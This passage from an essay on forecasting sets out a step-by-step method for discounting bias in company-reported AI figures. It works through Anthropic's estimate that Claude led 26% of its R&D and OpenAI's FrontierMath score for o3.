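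The formula shows roughly how much misjudging a figure's bias spread adds to the typical forecast error. If the true spread is 2 points but the forecaster assumes 10, they give the report too little weight, and the typical error rises from 3.0 points to 5.4. If the true spread is 10 and the forecaster assumes 2, the typical error rises from 7.2 to 9.4. The two mistakes add almost the same amount of error, so there is no general reason to prefer the sceptical one.

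### A procedure, with Anthropic's 26% as an example

1. Decide whether the question is about what the system can do or what the company will report.
2. Write down a prior and its uncertainty before looking at the company's figure.
3. Check what the company counted and what it used for comparison. Correct any mismatch before discounting for bias, because an allowance of a few points can't repair a comparison like Tesla's, which was wrong by about a factor of three.
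4. Decide how far outsiders can check the figure, then choose an average bias and a spread.
5. Calculate the new estimate. Count several reports from one company as roughly one if they probably share a bias.
6. For a forecast date, ask whether the bias could have changed between reports.
7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible biases. If the answer changes a decision, look for an outside check.

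Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 is a company-only figure. A forecaster might want to know what share Claude led in the judgment of people familiar with the projects. Suppose the prior for that share is 15 ± 10. Anthropic's figure may be too high, because "led" could cover work in which a person chose the question and because a version of Claude did the rating, so a bias of 5 ± 10 is reasonable. With many work sessions the noise is small, say 1 point. The weight is then 100/201, or 0.50, and the new estimate is 15 + 0.50 × (26 − 5 − 15), which is 18 ± 7.

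If the average bias were zero, the estimate would be 20, and if the spread were also only 5, it would be 24. All of these estimates are far above the under 1% that Anthropic gave for February, so we can be much more certain that Claude's role grew than of how large it was in August.

If the question is whether Anthropic will report more than 40% for February 2027, the forecaster should start from 26% with no discount, since any constant bias will also affect the next figure. The forecaster should then estimate the chance that Anthropic keeps the same definition and publishes the result.

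### Whether the bias carries over to figures nobody can check

The weakest input in that calculation is the bias of 5 ± 10, which comes from scores that outsiders could check. Companies probably report public benchmark scores more honestly because they know someone may rerun the tests. For figures that outsiders can't check, the average bias could be much larger. It could also be negative when a company wants to look less capable or less dangerous. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled its research speed suggested a smaller speedup than its private analysis did.

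Since even the direction is uncertain, forecasters should respond mainly by widening the spread. In the example with a prior of 60 ± 10 and a report of 80, raising the spread from 10 to 20 lowers the weight to 0.20 and the new estimate from 67 to 63. The choice between 10 and 20 therefore affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation, and there are no data yet that can settle it.

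Some evidence comes from figures that outsiders could test only later. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was about 15 points higher than Epoch's first result for the released model, one standard deviation above an average bias of 5 points. But companies choose which models to release and which records to open, so these aren't a random sample of company-only figures. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting has too few resolved predictions to calibrate its methods. Forecasters could build a better record by writing down the bias they expect in each company-only figure when it appears, then scoring that guess if outsiders can later check the figure.
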